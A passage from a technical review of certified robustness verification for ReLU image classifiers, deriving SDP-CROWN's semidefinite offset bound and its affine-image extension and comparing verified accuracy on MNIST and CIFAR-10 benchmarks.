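The semidefinite bounds also loosen as the radius grows, but much more slowly than those from the triangle relaxation. At radius 0.7, half of BM-Full's certificates on the ordinary network depend on the limits for hidden neurons. None of these networks had Lipschitz regularisation, so the semidefinite relaxation doesn't need it.

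On the MNIST MLP in the 2025 benchmark, BM-Full certified 53% of images, compared with an upper bound of 54% from attacks. It took about 0.3 hours per image, and Chiu and colleagues could not run it on the other eight networks. The next smallest network, the MNIST ConvSmall, has about 5.6 times as many inputs and neurons. If the running time grows cubically, one image would take more than two days.

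### Deriving the new offset

SDP-CROWN applies the relaxation to one layer at a time and solves it by formula. Suppose a layer's pre-activations z lie in a ball with centre ẑ and radius r, and the backward pass has reached the expression c·ReLU(z). α-CROWN supplies a slope g. The best offset for that slope is the largest h for which

c·ReLU(z) ≥ g·z + h for every z in the ball.

This h is the minimum of c·ReLU(z) − g·z over the ball, and finding a good lower bound on it takes three steps.

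The first step splits z into a positive part p = ReLU(z) and a negative part q = ReLU(−z), so that z = p − q. For each neuron, at least one of the two is zero. The quantity to minimise becomes linear,

(c − g)·p + g·q,

and the ball becomes a condition on sums of squares:

Σ(pᵢ² + qᵢ²) − 2ẑ·(p − q) ≤ r² − ‖ẑ‖₂².

The second step relaxes the squares by replacing pᵢ² with a new variable Pᵢ and qᵢ² with Qᵢ. For each neuron, it requires the 3 × 3 matrix with rows (1, pᵢ, qᵢ), (pᵢ, Pᵢ, 0) and (qᵢ, 0, Qᵢ) to be positive semidefinite. The condition for the ball contains no product of two different neurons, so n small matrices replace one n × n matrix. The neurons are linked only by the ball's limit on their total squared distance from its center.

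In effect, the relaxation lets a neuron be a mixture of an on state and an off state, as long as the mixture satisfies the budget on average.

The third step takes the dual, which replaces the budget with a price λ. We can check the result without any matrices. Inside the ball, (λ/2)(‖z − ẑ‖₂² − r²) is never positive when λ > 0, so adding it to c·ReLU(z) − g·z can only lower the value. The new expression is a sum of separate terms for each neuron, so each neuron's minimum is easy to find. If the neuron is on, its term is a·p + λp²/2 with a = cᵢ − gᵢ − λẑᵢ. The minimum is −a²/(2λ) if a is negative and zero otherwise. The off case is the same with a = gᵢ + λẑᵢ. Taking the worse case for each neuron and adding everything up gives the theorem of Chiu and colleagues:

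h(g, λ) = −½ [ λ(r² − ‖ẑ‖₂²) + ‖φ‖₂²/λ ],

where φᵢ = min(cᵢ − gᵢ − λẑᵢ, gᵢ + λẑᵢ, 0).

Every positive λ gives a valid offset. The software adds one variable λ per layer and adjusts it together with the slopes α in the same gradient steps, without solving a semidefinite program.

### When the ball is centred at zero

If ẑ = 0, then φ doesn't depend on λ. The best price is λ = ‖φ‖₂/r, and the offset becomes

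h = −r ‖min(c − g, g, 0)‖₂.

When the slopes come from α-CROWN, the vector inside the norm is the negative part of g, so the offset is the best possible one described earlier. It has an ℓ2 norm where ordinary bound propagation has an ℓ1 norm.

In the sum of n ReLUs, every entry of both c − g and g is −½, so the offset is −ρ√n/2 and the final bound is −ρ√n, which is exact.

The value of λ doesn't have to be very accurate. For 100 neurons and ρ = 1, the best λ is 5, which gives an offset of −5. Halving or doubling λ gives −6.25, still far above the −50 from bound propagation.

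### When it is centred elsewhere

Around a real image, the centre is almost never zero, so neither the √n comparison nor the proof of exactness applies. The thresholded example shows what can go wrong. The task is to find an upper bound on S(x), the sum of ReLU(xᵢ − 1) over 100 neurons, on a ball of radius ρ centred at zero, so the pre-activations xᵢ − 1 are centred at −1.

With α-CROWN's slope and the best λ, SDP-CROWN's bound on S is 10(ρ − 1) when ρ is above about 1.11. At ρ = 4 the bound is 30. Linear bound propagation gives 165, the Lipschitz bound is 40, and the true maximum is 4.

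Most of the remaining error comes from the slope. α-CROWN fixes the slope of each upper line so that the line fits the whole interval, and no choice of offset can make up for a slope that suits the box and not the ball. The theorem holds for any slope, however. With a slope of zero and λ = ½, it gives

S(x) ≤ ρ²/4,

which is exactly 4 at ρ = 4. (One can confirm this directly, since t − 1 is never more than t²/4.) If the margin is a starting value minus S(x), the methods certify these radii:

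| Margin at the centre | True robust radius | Linear bound propagation | Lipschitz bound | SDP-CROWN, slope from α-CROWN | SDP-CROWN formula, best slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.47 | 1.09 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.47 |
| 10 | 6.32 | 1.18 | 1 | 2 | 6.32 |
| 20 | 8.94 | 1.36 | 2 | 3 | 8.94 |
| 50 | 14.1 | 1.91 | 5 | 6 | 14.1 |

The new offset can be worse than the old one. At ρ = 1 no neuron can activate, and α-CROWN proves that S is zero. SDP-CROWN's formula gives 0.25, because the relaxation allows a mixture that sets one input to 2 a quarter of the time and to 0 otherwise. The mixture's average squared length is 1, which is within the budget, even though an input of 2 is outside the ball. Both offsets are valid for the same slope, so a verifier can avoid this looseness by keeping the higher one. An extension in the 2025 appendix goes further by requiring the linear bound to hold only where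 the ball and the box overlap.

### Where does each layer's ball come from?

The theorem needs a ball around the pre-activations of every layer. SDP-CROWN gets it in the same way as the simple Lipschitz bound. The centre is the layer's pre-activation for the original image, and the radius is

r⁽ᵏ⁾ = ‖W⁽ᵏ⁾‖₂ · … · ‖W⁽¹⁾‖₂ · ρ.

An underestimated norm would make a ball too small and the certificate invalid, so the warning about the power method applies here too.

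The 2025 appendix gives the centre as W⁽ᵏ⁾ … W⁽¹⁾x̂, with no ReLUs between the matrices, which can't be right in general. For example, with a single input of −5, a radius of 1 and two layers whose weights are both 1, the first ReLU outputs zero for every permitted input. The second pre-activation is therefore always zero, but the printed formula puts it between −6 and −4. The error doesn't affect the theorem, and the formula is valid with the network's actual pre-activations.

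Unlike the Lipschitz bound, SDP-CROWN carries a linear function back from the output to the input. This keeps the sign of each effect, so opposite effects can cancel. At each ReLU layer, the ℓ2 ball limits how much the function's offset can fall.

### Results on the nine retrained networks

The table compares SDP-CROWN with the earlier methods in the 2025 benchmark, at the same radii as before. "Best search" is the highest score among the three verifiers that use branch and bound.

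| Network | Attack upper bound | Best search | LipNaive | SDP-CROWN | Seconds per image, α-CROWN | Seconds per image, SDP-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST MLP | 54% | 41% | 29% | 32.5% | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 84.5% | 19.5% | 77.5% | 81.5% | 17 | 12 |
| MNIST ConvLarge | 84% | 0% | 77% | 79.5% | 66 | 88 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A | 55.5% | 20% | 39% | 49% | 3.8 | 12 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B | 59.5% | 3% | 33% | 49.5% | 8.7 | 16 |
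| CIFAR-10 CNN-C | 47% | 36% | 36.5% | 42.5% | 5.8 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 52.5% | 18% | 33% | 43.5% | 4.4 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvDeep | 50.5% | 31.5% | 39.5% | 46% | 9.2 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge | 72.5% | 6% | 47.5% | 63.5% | 47 | 73 |

On the CIFAR-10 ConvLarge network, SDP-CROWN certifies 127 of the 145 images that PGD cannot break. Across the eight convolutional networks, it closes between 80% and 96% of the gap between α-CROWN and the attack upper bound, while search closed at most 51%.

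SDP-CROWN also does better than LipNaive on every network, by 2.5 to 16.5 percentage points. The gain is smallest on MNIST ConvLarge, where LipNaive was already within 7 points of the attack bound, and largest on CNN-B.

SDP-CROWN took up to 3.2 times as long as α-CROWN in Chiu and colleagues' 2025 timings, and between 1.4 and 4.4 times as long when they repeated the comparison on newer GPUs in 2026. These timings don't quite support their description of the extra parameter's overhead as negligible. SDP-CROWN is still far faster than search, which averaged more than 280 seconds per image on ConvLarge. The repeated scores were identical on eight networks and half a point lower on ConvDeep.

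The exception is the MLP, where SDP-CROWN certifies 32.5%, less than all three search-based verifiers and about 20 percentage points less than BM-Full. The network has only 200 ReLUs, so search can split a large share of the unstable neurons within the time limit. The gap to BM-Full shows how much SDP-CROWN can lose by using one ball per layer and α-CROWN's slopes instead of a single relaxation of the whole network.

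The 2026 paper's results indicate roughly how much the slopes matter. On these nine networks, its new method uses the same spectral-norm balls as SDP-CROWN and differs mainly in optimising the slopes freely. It scores 44% on the MLP, closing more than half of the gap between SDP-CROWN and BM-Full. On the other eight networks, it gains only 2 to 4 points over SDP-CROWN.

### What does this success establish about the cause?

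SDP-CROWN keeps α-CROWN's backward pass, slopes, and single linear bound per layer, and changes only the offset. On the MNIST ConvLarge network, this change raises verified accuracy from 0% to 79.5%. α-CROWN therefore fails to certify these images because its bounds must hold for combinations of neuron values that no permitted input can produce, not because it uses linear bounds or propagates them layer by layer.

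The small gains from LP-All and the large ones from LipNaive fit this explanation. On the CIFAR-10 ConvLarge model, SDP-CROWN scores 61 points higher than α-CROWN, and LipNaive scores 45 points higher than α-CROWN.

But the comparison doesn't test the √n argument alone. SDP-CROWN also uses the product of the spectral norms, which α-CROWN does not, and the networks' training kept that product small. Part of the gain may come from the balls describing the deeper layers better than α-CROWN's accumulated intervals do, whatever the shape of the original perturbation. Separating the two effects would require also running both verifiers on the same networks under ℓ∞, with layer balls large enough to enclose the ℓ∞ box, and neither paper reports this.

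The box causes only part of the gap on the MLP. SDP-CROWN replaces the box with a ball but is still 21.5 points below the attack bound, and better slopes over the same balls recover 11.5 of those points.

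## What remains loose in networks not trained for a small Lipschitz constant?

On the five networks trained without a Lipschitz penalty, SDP-CROWN certifies only 9% to 42% of images, although attacks leave 53% to 98.5% correctly classified. It closes 13% to 42% of the gap between α-CROWN and the attack upper bound, compared with at least 80% on the retrained convolutional networks. In 2026, Chiu and colleagues traced this weakness to both kinds of loss. SDP-CROWN encloses each layer's pre-activations in a set that can be far too wide in some directions, and it uses slopes from α-CROWN that don't suit that set. Their method, affine-image SDP-CROWN, reduces both losses and certifies 37.5% to 90.5% of images on the same networks, or 42% to 96.5% with branch and bound.

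### Tilted ellipsoids

A weight matrix turns a ball of inputs into an ellipsoid of pre-activations whose axes usually don't line up with the individual neurons. SDP-CROWN needs an axis-aligned ellipsoid, because its formula for the offset treats the neurons separately once it has fixed a Lagrange multiplier for the ℓ2 constraint they share.

An extension in the 2025 paper replaces the ball with an ellipsoid that has a separate half-length for each neuron. It starts from the half-range aᵢ of each neuron, the furthest that neuron can move on its own. An ellipsoid with these half-lengths is generally too small, because several neurons may move far at once. The method multiplies all the half-lengths by the smallest common factor κ that makes the ellipsoid contain the whole image. For n neurons, κ is 1 if their weight vectors are at right angles to each other and √n if they are all parallel.

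Chiu and colleagues illustrated this in 2025 with two neurons, z₁ = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ and z₂ = 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, on a ball of radius 1 centred at zero. The matrix stretches one direction by 1.618 and another by 0.618, so the true set is a tilted ellipse with those half-lengths. The neurons' half-ranges are 0.707 and 1.581, and κ is 1.203. The enclosing ellipse therefore has half-lengths of 0.851 and 1.902, and its area is 1.618 times the true one. (The paper prints half-lengths of 0.546 and 1.936, which can't be right, since z₁ alone can reach 0.707.)

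To compare widths fairly, one can rescale the neurons so that the enclosing ellipsoid becomes a ball of radius 1. The largest singular value of the rescaled weight matrix is then 1, and the smallest is the true set's half-width in its narrowest direction. The enclosure is too wide in that direction by a factor equal to the ratio of these values, the matrix's condition number, which is 1.618 in this example.

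To see the effect on a bound, suppose 10 neurons all read the input x₁, another 90 each read their own input, and the verifier computes an upper bound on the sum of all 100 ReLUs over a ball of radius 1 centred at zero. The true maximum is √(10² + 90) ≈ 13.8. Every neuron has a half-range of 1, but the ten copies always take the same value, so κ = √10. The enclosing set is therefore a ball of radius 3.16, which allows each of the other 90 neurons more than three times its real range. SDP-CROWN gives a bound of 22.7, compared with 31.6 for the Lipschitz bound and 56.9 for α-CROWN.

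Later layers can magnify the directions that the enclosure has widened. Suppose the true set is an ellipse with half-lengths 10 and 0.1, tilted by 45 degrees. Its enclosure is a disc of radius 10. If the next layer shrinks the long direction tenfold and stretches the short one tenfold, and both neurons are always on, the true set becomes a disc of radius 1, while the enclosure becomes an ellipse with a half-length of 100 in the stretched direction. The interval limits from the backward pass would still be exact, because no neuron is unstable. But an ellipsoid much wider than the box formed by those limits doesn't tighten the bounds, so SDP-CROWN would do no better than α-CROWN.

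The condition number alone can't explain why SDP-CROWN fails on some networks and not on others. The first layer of the MNIST CNN-small turns 784 pixel values into 3,136 pre-activations, so the true set is flat in at least 2,352 directions and the ratio of its widths is infinite. The retrained ConvSmall has identical layers and therefore the same infinite ratio, yet SDP-CROWN certifies 81.5% of images on it. The overall size of the enclosure must matter as well. If the spectral norms multiply to about 1, the enclosing ball stays small enough to be useful even if its shape is poor, but if they multiply to 1,132, the same kind of error can far exceed the margin.

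The three CIFAR-10 networks fit this explanation. The product of the spectral norms and the radius rises from 10 for the ordinarily trained network to 56 for CNN-A-Adv4 and 79 for CNN-A-Adv, while the share of the gap that SDP-CROWN closes falls from 42% to 27% and 13%. The pattern doesn't hold across datasets, because the two MNIST networks have higher products than all three, yet SDP-CROWN closes 41% and 34% of the gap on them.

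### Slopes that fit the wrong set

Even when the ellipsoid is exact, SDP-CROWN can be loose because it takes its slopes from α-CROWN. Chiu and colleagues note that these slopes cause no functional loss when the set is centred at zero, but can cause some when it is centred elsewhere.

Suppose the pre-activations z₁ and z₂ of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1 centred at (−0.5, −0.5), and a verifier is computing an upper bound on ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂). The true maximum is 0.5, at the point (0.5, −0.5). Each pre-activation ranges from −1.5 to 0.5, so the line that bounds each ReLU from above has a slope of 0.25.

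| Method | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 0.854 |
| SDP-CROWN's offset, slope 0.25 | 0.729 |
| Best possible offset for slope 0.25 | 0.707 |
| SDP-CROWN's formula, slope 0 | 0.5, exact |

SDP-CROWN's offset is close to the best one for the inherited slope, so nearly all of the remaining error comes from the slope. The new method therefore optimises the slopes freely at every layer, using the same kind of gradient steps that already adjust α.

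### Keeping the exact image

The other change is to keep the tilted ellipsoid. The new method requires its linear bound to hold only for pre-activations z that lie within the interval limits, lie in the axis-aligned ellipsoid, and have the form z = Wx + b for some x in the previous layer's ellipsoid. The last condition gives the method its name, since Wx + b is an affine function of x. In the first layer, the previous set is the input ball itself, so these conditions describe the possible pre-activations exactly.

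The new offset follows from an argument much like the one for SDP-CROWN. Let the previous layer's ellipsoid have centre x̂ and half-lengths d, let D be the diagonal matrix with d on its diagonal, and write x = x̂ + Du, where u has length at most 1. The pre-activations are then ẑ + WDu. SDP-CROWN sets one price λ for the whole layer, while the new method sets a separate price λⱼ > 0 for moving each neuron away from its centre ẑⱼ. The total price is

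Σⱼ λⱼ(zⱼ − ẑⱼ)² = uᵀMu, where M = D Wᵀ diag(λ) W D.

If σ is at least the largest eigenvalue of M, the total price never exceeds σ. Half the difference between them is therefore never positive, and adding it to c·ReLU(z) − g·z can only lower the value. The result again splits into one small problem per neuron, which gives the offset

h = −½ [ σ + Σⱼ (φⱼ²/λⱼ − λⱼẑⱼ²) ],

where φⱼ = min(cⱼ − gⱼ − λⱼẑⱼ, gⱼ + λⱼẑⱼ, 0).

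Any slopes g and any positive multipliers give a valid bound. If all the multipliers are equal, the bound reduces to SDP-CROWN's formula for a ball. The full theorem has two more sets of multipliers, one for the axis-aligned ellipsoid and one for the upper lines of the ReLUs.

### The scaled Gershgorin test

σ is difficult to handle because it must be at least the largest eigenvalue of M. This is a semidefinite condition on a matrix with a row for every input to the layer, and the matrix changes at each gradient step because the Lagrange multipliers do. Chiu and colleagues judge that enforcing the condition exactly would be far too slow.

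SDP-CROWN avoids the problem by setting σ to the squared spectral norm of WD times the largest price. This is valid but ignores which neurons have high prices and in which directions they move. The new method instead uses a scaled form of Gershgorin's theorem, which bounds the eigenvalues of a matrix by sums along its rows. For any list of positive numbers l, let

γᵢ(M, l) = max{ 0, Mᵢᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} (lⱼ/lᵢ)|Mᵢⱼ| },

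and set σ to the largest γᵢ. This is never less than the largest eigenvalue.

The choice of scaling l can make a large difference to how tight the test is. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) has a largest eigenvalue of 5. With l = (1, 1), the row values are 3 and 6, so σ = 6. With l = (1, 2), both are 5, so σ = 5, which is exact. The method optimises l together with the dual variables and slopes. With the best l, the test is loose only because it ignores cancellation between positive and negative entries of M.

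In the example with ten copied neurons, M is diagonal, so there is nothing to cancel and the test is exact. The new bound is 13.8, the true maximum.

Cancellation matters a lot for a dense layer. With 784 inputs, 784 neurons and random weights, the row sums are roughly six times the largest eigenvalue. If the set is centred at zero, this makes the offset about 2.4 times as large as necessary.

The test is better suited to convolutional layers, because Mᵢⱼ can be non-zero only if some filter position covers both input i and input j. For a k × k filter, such inputs are less than k pixels apart in each direction, so each input interacts with a patch of at most (2k − 1) × (2k − 1) positions. All five networks use 4 × 4 filters in the first layer, which gives a patch of at most 49 positions. Each row of M therefore has at most 49 non-zero entries out of 784 on MNIST, and at most 147 out of 3,072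 on CIFAR-10. The GPU code lists the interactions within each filter window in parallel and never builds the full matrix. Because each row has fewer terms, less cancellation can be lost.

The bound can replace α-CROWN's inside the branch-and-bound framework of β-CROWN. Each subproblem starts from the multipliers of its parent problem, so it needs only a few gradient steps. Chiu and colleagues keep λ and the scaling l at their values from before the search, so the software computes the row sums only once. Re-optimising λ and l for each subproblem could give tighter bounds but would take longer.

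### Results on the five networks

The table gives verified accuracy at the same radii as before. "Search" means branch and bound with a limit of 150 seconds.

| Network and radius | Original SDP-CROWN | Affine-image SDP-CROWN | Affine-image SDP-CROWN with search | Attack upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-small, ordinary training, 0.15 | 42% | 69% | 86.5% | 98% |
| MNIST CNN-small, adversarial training, 0.25 | 33% | 90.5% | 96.5% | 98.5% |
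| CIFAR-10 CNN-small, ordinary training, 8/255 | 34.5% | 51.5% | 61.5% | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv, 32/255 | 9% | 39.5% | 49% | 63.5% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv4, 32/255 | 14.5% | 37.5% | 42% | 53% |

Without search, the new method certifies 17 to 57.5 percentage points more than the original SDP-CROWN. On CNN-A-Adv, the new method certifies about three times as many images as β-CROWN, which certifies more than the original SDP-CROWN.

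Search also helps much more when it starts from better bounds. On the adversarially trained MNIST network, β-CROWN certifies 2.5% of images and takes an average of 147 seconds. The same search framework with the new bounds certifies 96.5% in 7 seconds. Across the five networks, search closes 29% to 75% of the gap that the new method leaves, compared with 3% to 28% of the gap that α-CROWN leaves.

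Before search, the new method takes 21 to 25 seconds per image on the CIFAR-10 networks, about three times as long as the original SDP-CROWN. With search, it takes 40 to 49 seconds, less than half as long as the older search-based verifiers.

These results weaken the case for retraining networks to have a small Lipschitz constant, since retraining now gives up accuracy for a much smaller gain in certification, or possibly none. CNN-A-Adv is more accurate than the retrained CNN-A, and the new method with search certifies it on 49% of images at radius 32/255, compared with 54% for the retrained network at the smaller radius of 24/255. On MNIST, the adversarially trained network has higher accuracy and higher verified accuracy than the retrained one with the same layers, though at a radius of 0.25 instead of 0.3.

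Training directly for certificates may still give better results. In 2018, training on a convex relaxation reached 51.09% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, slightly more than the 49% for CNN-A-Adv at a smaller radius. The 49% was measured on only 200 test images and has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the comparison is inconclusive.

### Results on the retrained networks

On the nine retrained networks, the ball computed from the spectral norms is already nearly tight, so the new method uses free slopes but not the affine image.

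| Network | Original SDP-CROWN | New method | New method with search | Attack upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST MLP | 32.5% | 44% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 81.5% | 84% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| MNIST ConvLarge | 79.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 84% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A | 49% | 51.5% | 54% | 55.5% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B | 49.5% | 52.5% | 58% | 59.5% |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-C | 42.5% | 45% | 45.5% | 47% |
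| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 43.5% | 47.5% | 51% | 52.5% |
| CIFAR-10 ConvDeep | 45.5% | 47.5% | 49.5% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 ConvLarge | 63.5% | 66.5% | 70.5% | 72.5% |

With search, every score is within two percentage points (at most four images) of the attack upper bound, so verification is close to solved for these networks at these radii. That includes the largest network, the CIFAR-10 ConvLarge, which takes 14 seconds per image.

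### Which change matters most?

Chiu and colleagues compared versions of the method by plotting the lower bound on the margin, averaged over 20 images with nine rival classes each, against the radius. On the networks without Lipschitz regularisation, free slopes gave a tighter bound than the original SDP-CROWN, the affine image with l fixed at 1 gave a tighter one still, and optimising l gave the tightest. On the retrained networks, the versions of the new method gave nearly the same bounds, as expected if the ball is already a good enclosure.

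The advantage also grew with the radius. All the methods gave similar bounds at small radii, because few neurons are unstable there and the shape of the enclosing set hardly matters. As the radius increased, the bounds from α-CROWN and the original SDP-CROWN fell much faster.

The comparison doesn't show how many more images each change certifies, because the paper reports verified accuracy only for the complete method. By the paper's own definitions, the benefit of optimising l comes from lower functional loss, although the paper attributes it to lower geometric loss. Optimising l leaves the weights and the set of pre-activations unchanged and affects only how tight an offset the method can prove over that set.

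### What is still loose

With search, certified accuracy is 11 to 14.5 percentage points below the attack upper bound on the three CIFAR-10 networks and 11.5 points below it on the ordinarily trained MNIST network. On CNN-A-Adv, 29 of the 200 images have neither a certificate nor a known adversarial example.

Some of the looseness probably comes from using the affine image only in the first layer in these experiments. Each of the five networks has two more hidden layers, where the method still relies on intervals and axis-aligned ellipsoids. Chiu and colleagues argue that the affine image should help in later layers too, but they don't test this.

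The method would help less in later layers than in the first. The theorem describes the previous layer's outputs by an axis-aligned ellipsoid, so the method captures the tilt that one weight matrix produces but discards it before applying the next. The theorem allows other affine images, including ones that combine information from several layers, but the paper leaves finding and certifying these to future work.

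The row-sum test also becomes less suitable deeper in the network. The second convolution in the MNIST networks has 16 input channels on a 14 × 14 grid, so a row of M can have 784 non-zero entries out of 3,136, or 25%, compared with 6% in the first layer. The fully connected layers after it have no sparsity.

The method currently supports only ReLU networks. A corollary extends it to other norms (for ℓ∞, it sums the row values γᵢ instead of taking the largest), but all the experiments use ℓ2. For ℓ∞, *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (Maleki, Sadig and colleagues, 2026) tracks only selected products of neuron values. At radius 0.1 on one MNIST network, it certifies 52.31% of images, compared with 12.31% for a linear relaxation and 86.15% for a full semidefinite relaxation.

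No one has reported results for the affine-image method on images larger than 32 × 32, and the largest network without Lipschitz regularisation in these tests has about 6,200 ReLUs. The first-layer calculation should scale to larger images. For a 224 × 224 colour image and 4 × 4 filters, M would have at most about 22 million non-zero entries, which fits easily on a GPU. The later layers will probably be harder, because a larger network has more unstable neurons there and the method still relies on the older enclosures.
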